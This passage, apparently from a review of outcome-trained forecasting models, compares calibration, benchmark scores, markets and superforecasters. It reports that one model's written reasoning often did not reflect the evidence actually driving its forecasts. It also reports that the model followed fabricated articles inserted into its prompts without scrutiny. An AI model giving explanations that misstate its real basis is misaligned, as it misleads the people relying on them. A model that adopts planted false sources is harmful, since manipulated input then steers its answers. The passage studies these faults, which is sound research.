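If a model has learned a general sense of when it is likely to be wrong, its calibration should also improve on questions unrelated to the news. Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B without articles on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Calibration improved on all three. They suggest using the model's improved calibration to reduce false answers, for instance by having it reply "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 0.1.

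A general drop in confidence could explain this improvement, though the base rate of news events can't. If the original model was overconfident on all three sets, lowering every stated probability would improve its calibration without making it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which a rule for abstaining requires.

The same question arises about the model's gains in consistency between related forecasts. Chandak and colleagues measured inconsistency in two ways, one of which was the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions. By this measure, inconsistency fell by 75% for questions about whether two events will both happen, but rose by 46% for questions about an event and its opposite.

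A general shift towards no would produce both changes. Suppose a model gives two events probabilities of 0.9 each and gives 0.7 to both happening, which logically must be at least 0.8. Lowering all three numbers by 0.1 removes the contradiction. But if it gives an event 0.6 and its opposite 0.4, the same reduction makes them add up to 0.8 instead of 1. A shift towards no can't explain every improvement, because violations also fell by 67% on a check that an event is at least as likely as anything that implies it, and lowering both numbers equally would not have helped there.

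### Reasoning that fits the outcome

A model's forecasts can improve even if its reasoning doesn't. Training may even make the reasoning worse if it rewards the rationalising that Xu and colleagues warn about. When an unlikely event happens, the training update reinforces whatever arguments led to a high probability, even if the evidence at the time didn't support them.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that training on single outcomes made calibration worse in practice. They attribute this to noisy labels and damage to the model's reasoning. Their model estimated the chance of winning an American football game. They replaced each game's result with the share of past games won from a similar position, and either had the model answer directly or kept the training update from changing its reasoning. With these changes,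 the model matched the betting market's calibration and Brier score.

The combined method both changed the label and protected the reasoning, so its success doesn't show how much the reasoning had been damaged. Calibration doesn't have to get worse, since all five rules improved it in Turtel and colleagues' experiment. The new label would also be hard to produce for news, because it is a frequency calculated from similar cases. Thousands of football games have passed through similar positions, but few summits closely resemble the one in Delhi.

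Researchers tested whether the written reasoning of Eternis-Forecaster 8B reflects the evidence behind its forecasts by removing one article at a time from the prompt, 1,303 times in all. The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two answers to the same prompt, so a reader could not have told from it that the missing article mattered.

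The researchers also inserted a fabricated article into the prompts for 489 questions. The model followed the false report and cited it on 81% of them, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. It therefore usually disclosed its use of the fake source but did little to question it. A forecaster with good judgement would have given an unsupported report less weight, so training on outcomes had not taught this model to evaluate its sources carefully.

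The larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B gave almost the same confidence with or without reasoning first, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set. Flawed reasoning may therefore do limited harm to such a model's forecasts but still mislead people who rely on the explanation. These experiments tested models already trained to forecast, so they can't show whether training caused the faults. Repeating the article removals on the original Qwen3-8B would help to determine this.

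## Comparing trained models with each other, with markets and with people

Most studies of outcome training used their own test questions, and few tested each other's models. The table gives their main results. Lower scores are better except in Mantic's row. Brier scores run from 0 to 1 except in AlphaBet's row, where they run from 0 to 2.

| Study | Starting model | Training questions | Label and reward | Test set | Before | After | Strongest comparison |
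|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, February 2024 | GPT-4 | 3,762 | Outcome and crowd forecast; imitation | 914 later questions | 0.186 | 0.179 | Human crowd, 0.149 |
| DPO study, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9,427 | Outcome; ranked pairs | 2,300 later questions | 0.212 | 0.197 | GPT-4o, 0.196 |
| Polymarket study, May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 110,000 | Outcome; Brier | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market price, 0.151 |
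| OpenForecaster-8B, December 2025 | Qwen3-8B | About 54,000 | Correct answer; accuracy plus Brier | 1,614 questions without news | 0.185 | 0.157 | Qwen3-8B with a correction curve, 0.141 |
| Future-as-Label, January 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Outcome; log | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, 0.211 |
| Mantic, March 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | About 10,000 | Outcome; Brier | Metaculus tournament, second quarter of 2025 | 38.6 points | 45.8 points | Gemini 3 Pro, slightly lower |
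| Scoring-rule experiments, 2026 | GPT-OSS-120B | 7,076 | Outcome; Brier | 965 news questions | 0.186 | 0.165 | Constant base rate, 0.204 |
| AlphaBet, October 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events | Outcome; Brier | 230 Polymarket events | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.624 |

The score of 0.190 in the Polymarket study comes from combining seven forecasts per question. OpenForecaster's scores come from the later test by Dai and colleagues, because its own main test used open-ended questions.

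Several of the comparison models are now old. GPT-4o and o1, which the Polymarket study used, were leading models in 2024, and Qwen3-235B dates from 2025. A trained model that beat them was competitive at the time, but those results don't show how it would compare with the general models of late 2026.

### Scores from different question sets

Halawi and colleagues' system and the Future-as-Label model both scored 0.179, but on different questions, so the scores don't show that they forecast equally well. Market prices give an idea of how much the choice of questions affects scores. They scored 0.134 on the Polymarket questions Chai and colleagues used, 0.151 in the Polymarket study and 0.189 in *Do Your Own Research*. The gap between the highest and lowest of these, 0.055, is more than twice the 0.025 improvement from training in the Polymarket study.

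Differences in research tools and computing budgets also make systems harder to compare. Xu and colleagues decided against ranking systems across papers after a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers. Some of those papers left out details of the software around the model, and none of the eight that tested agents reported what it cost to run them.

The change in score on the same questions is a better guide to what training achieved, though a weak starting model has more room to improve. Another useful measure is the gap between the model's score and that of a market or crowd forecast made at the same time. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the human crowd by about a fifth, from 0.037 to 0.030. In the Polymarket study, training and averaging together narrowed the gap to the market by about two-fifths, from 0.064 to 0.039.

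Ye and colleagues used the log score to compare AlphaBet with the crowd. Before training, the model's average score was 0.726 below the crowd's, almost the same as for uniform guessing (0.727 below). Training reduced the gap to 0.399. These gaps mean that the untrained model typically gave the actual outcome about 48% of the probability the crowd gave it, and the trained model gave about 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 69%.

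### Sampling error and paired tests

A test score is an average over a sample of questions, so a different sample would give a different score. The ensemble in the Polymarket study scored 0.190, and Turtel and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval from 0.178 to 0.203. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, which is inside that interval. The difference of 0.011 between their unrounded scores was still statistically significant at the 5% level, because both models answered the same questions.

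When a strong favourite loses, nearly every forecaster gets a bad score. A *paired test* subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, which removes much of this shared variation. An *unpaired test* treats the two averages as if they came from separate sets of questions.

Testing both models on the same questions reduced the number needed to tell their scores apart. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.0064 for the ensemble's score. If o1's score had the same standard error and the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.009. A difference of 0.011 would then be only 1.2 standard errors, and each set would need about 3,400 questions for it to reach two standard errors. With shared questions, 1,265 were enough to reach that level, which implies a correlation of at least 0.6 between the two models'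 squared errors.

The February 2025 DPO study used unpaired tests although its models answered the same 2,300 questions. If the scores varied as much as in the later study, these tests could detect only differences of about 0.013 or more. The trained models were 0.001 and 0.004 behind GPT-4o, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they were as good. Their gains over the original models were larger, at 0.015 and 0.021, so the use of unpaired tests was less of a problem for that comparison.

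Repeated forecasts of one event share an outcome, so they are not independent. AlphaBet's test had 797 forecasts but only 230 events. Ye and colleagues calculated AlphaBet's confidence interval, 0.574 to 0.677, by repeatedly drawing random samples of events and keeping each event's forecasts together. With an interval that wide, the difference of 0.002 between AlphaBet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is very weak evidence of which is better.

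None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs with the same settings.

### The gap to the market

The trained ensemble in the Polymarket study was clearly less accurate than the market, by 0.039, and less well calibrated.

Traders could have newer information than the model. Turtel and colleagues took each market price from the exact time of the forecast, but their news search could filter only by day, so they gave the model only headlines from before the prediction date. One question was whether London's highest temperature on 16 February would be between 37 and 38°F. If the forecast date was the 16th, traders could check that morning's weather report, but the model couldn't. The gap between the model and the market therefore reflects a difference in information as well as judgement.

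Turtel and colleagues also left out questions nobody had traded. This makes the comparison with the market fairer, because the price of an untraded question may not reflect anyone's considered view.

A less accurate forecaster can still improve on the market when the two are combined. The model's Brier score is 0.190 and the market's is 0.151. A weighted average that gives the model a small enough weight will therefore beat the market alone if the average squared difference between their forecasts is more than 0.039, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.20. The study doesn't report a combined forecast, but it uses simulated bets to test whether the model's forecasts add information to the market's.

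### Simulated trading

For each question, the simulation bought one share that paid $1 if the bet won. It bet on yes if the model's forecast was above the market price and on no if it was below. Each share cost one cent more than the quoted price, to allow for fees and small price differences.

Across all 1,265 questions, the ensemble spent $433 and made a profit of $52, a return of 12%. The model trained with modified GRPO made $54, and o1 made $39. The ensemble's profit means it won 485 bets, compared with the roughly 420 wins implied by market prices. It paid an average of about 33 cents per share before the extra cent, so it tended to bet on the outcome with the lower market price.

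A model can have a worse Brier score than the market and still make money, because these bets depend only on whether its forecast is above or below the market price. Suppose the market price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.60 and the model forecasts 0.90. The model's error adds 0.09 to its expected Brier score, while the market's error adds only 0.01. But the model pays 51 cents for a yes share that is worth 60 cents on average. Its overconfidence doesn't reduce its profit, because it buys one share however much it disagrees with the market.

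The profit came almost entirely from questions with market prices between 40% and 60%. On those questions, the ensemble's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (interval 8.0 to 15.7) and returned about 20%. When prices were close to 0% or 100%, the ensemble did no better than chance against the market.

Training wasn't necessary to make a profit. The untrained model and o1 also made money, even when they had to bet on every question in the simulation. Some of the profit could therefore have come from a general bias in the prices, such as underdogs being too cheap. Simulating a simple strategy, such as always buying the cheaper side, would help test this.

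The $13 lead over o1 is also uncertain. If the two models took opposite sides on 200 questions priced near 50%, chance alone would give the difference in their profits a standard deviation of about $14. The lead would clearly exceed what chance would produce only if they disagreed on far fewer questions.

The simulation assumes that a share is always available within a cent of the last quoted price. On a thinly traded question, that price may be old, and the cheapest share on sale may cost several cents more. The ensemble's profit would disappear if the extra cost averaged about five cents a share. Larger bets would also push up the price, and money stays tied up until the question resolves. Turtel and colleagues caution that the result doesn't predict returns in financial markets, which are thousands of times larger and operate differently.

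### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

The best AI systems had come much closer to top human forecasters by late 2026. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are about data series such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. Its later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a smaller gap of 0.017, which the institute equated with about a year of progress. The institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

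By July 2026, several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which combines news searches with several language models, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results on the data questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

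The main weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the newest models answered entirely different questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a human result that has not been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasting, but the institute also warned that its own adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

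On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 on this measure and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022. The confidence intervals are much wider than the difference between these two results, and the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved questions. Of 527 entries, only these two had confidence intervals that were entirely better than the market. After correcting for the number of entries tested, none had a statistically significant lead over the market, and 442 were significantly worse.

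Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard can see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. On the published scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores about 50. Dominus calculates that copying the displayed price would score 70.9. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than copying it would score. Scores from models that see a price therefore can't be compared with those in the Polymarket study, where the models saw only news.

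A forecaster's published score can change when the pool of questions changes. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although it was based on the same two-year-old forecasts. The scale had changed because the questions in the pool had become harder for the market to predict.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions, so the comparison avoids the two-year gap in ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

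Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in summer 2026. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

General models with a simple setup were further behind. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus gave 65 of its own entries the same prompt and had them forecast from research summaries. For the first time, none of them finished in the overall top ten, and only one, built on GPT-5.1, reached the top twenty. An entry built on o1 had come first in early 2025. The spring 2026 winner also used general models, but it ran several research processes and combined repeated forecasts.

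The Metaculus Cup is open to the public and includes the Community Prediction, a combined forecast from Metaculus users. Mantic's system beat this crowd forecast and most of the professionals in the autumn 2025 Cup. General models without specialised research were still approaching the crowd's level in May 2026, according to a Metaculus chart described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

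*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer Cup's interim standings on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### Trained models among the leaders

It is hard to tell how much outcome training contributed to these results, because companies often don't explain how they train their systems. The top three entries in ForecastBench's preliminary results in July came from Torchcast, which uses a mix of its own trained models and commercial ones. In its account, the institute doesn't say what Torchcast trained its models on.

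Of the leading models, Foresight-v3 is the most likely to have been trained on outcomes. It comes from Lightning Rod, the company behind the Polymarket study, and runs on a single graphics processor. In early July it ranked fourth on ForecastBench, with 67.7 points to the superforecasters' 69.3, according to the company's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Lightning Rod has published several studies of outcome training, but it doesn't explain in this announcement how it trained Foresight-v3.

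Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that Mantic's early successes in the 2025 Cups came from general models without fine-tuning. Mantic's system came fourth among the AI systems in spring 2026, but Metaculus's report doesn't show whether it was using the trained model by then.

### Specialised training and general progress

The AlphaBet study is the clearest test of an outcome-trained model against general models from 2026. All the models searched the same news archive with the same tools. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale.

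| Model | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning setting | 0.624 | 0.497 |
| AlphaBet | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.653 | 0.556 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.663 | 0.514 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.719 | 0.555 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |

Training moved GLM-4.5-Air from last place to roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo, but it stayed behind Sonnet and Kimi on FutureX. Without training, the same GLM model reached 0.671 and 0.592 when it used BLF, a research procedure from Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting Using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) in which a model keeps an explicit record of its beliefs as it searches. Training therefore improved the model more than better instructions alone did, though the instructions produced more than half of the gain on Forecast-Dojo.

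These results and Mantic's ensemble experiments support the view that specialised training adds to general progress. When Mantic combined its trained model with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the best mixture gave the trained model 56% of the weight. With Grok 4 in place of GPT-5, the trained model's share was 48%. A developer can also repeat the training whenever a better starting model appears, and Mantic names the larger Kimi K2.5 as a candidate.

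Stronger general models may soon overtake any particular trained model. On Forecast-Dojo, AlphaBet's training was equivalent to about seven months of progress in general models, the time between the releases of GLM-4.5-Air in July 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.564 in separate Forecast-Dojo tests of general models. Its lead over AlphaBet was more than half as large as AlphaBet's gain from training, though the settings may have differed. GPT-5.6 Terra also forecast better than AlphaBet when given the articles AlphaBet had found.

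*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated in November that general models were about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and would match top humans by the end of the year. Some of those specialised systems are general models with research tools added, so the six-month gap isn't an estimate of how much outcome training adds.

Forecasting ability also seems to rise with general ability. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on forecasting events in two strategy games and a simulated epidemic. The models' ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with their ranking on a broad measure of capability. The correlation was much weaker for some kinds of question. It was only 0.18 on questions about the game FreeCiv with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, and no model beat the base rate on those questions.

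The two views are compatible, because a trained model can fall behind newer models while its training method still improves them. The evidence for the method comes mostly from small or older starting models, which had more obvious faults to correct. None of the studies in the main table trained successive generations of a model on the same questions, a test that would show whether the gain shrinks as the starting model improves.
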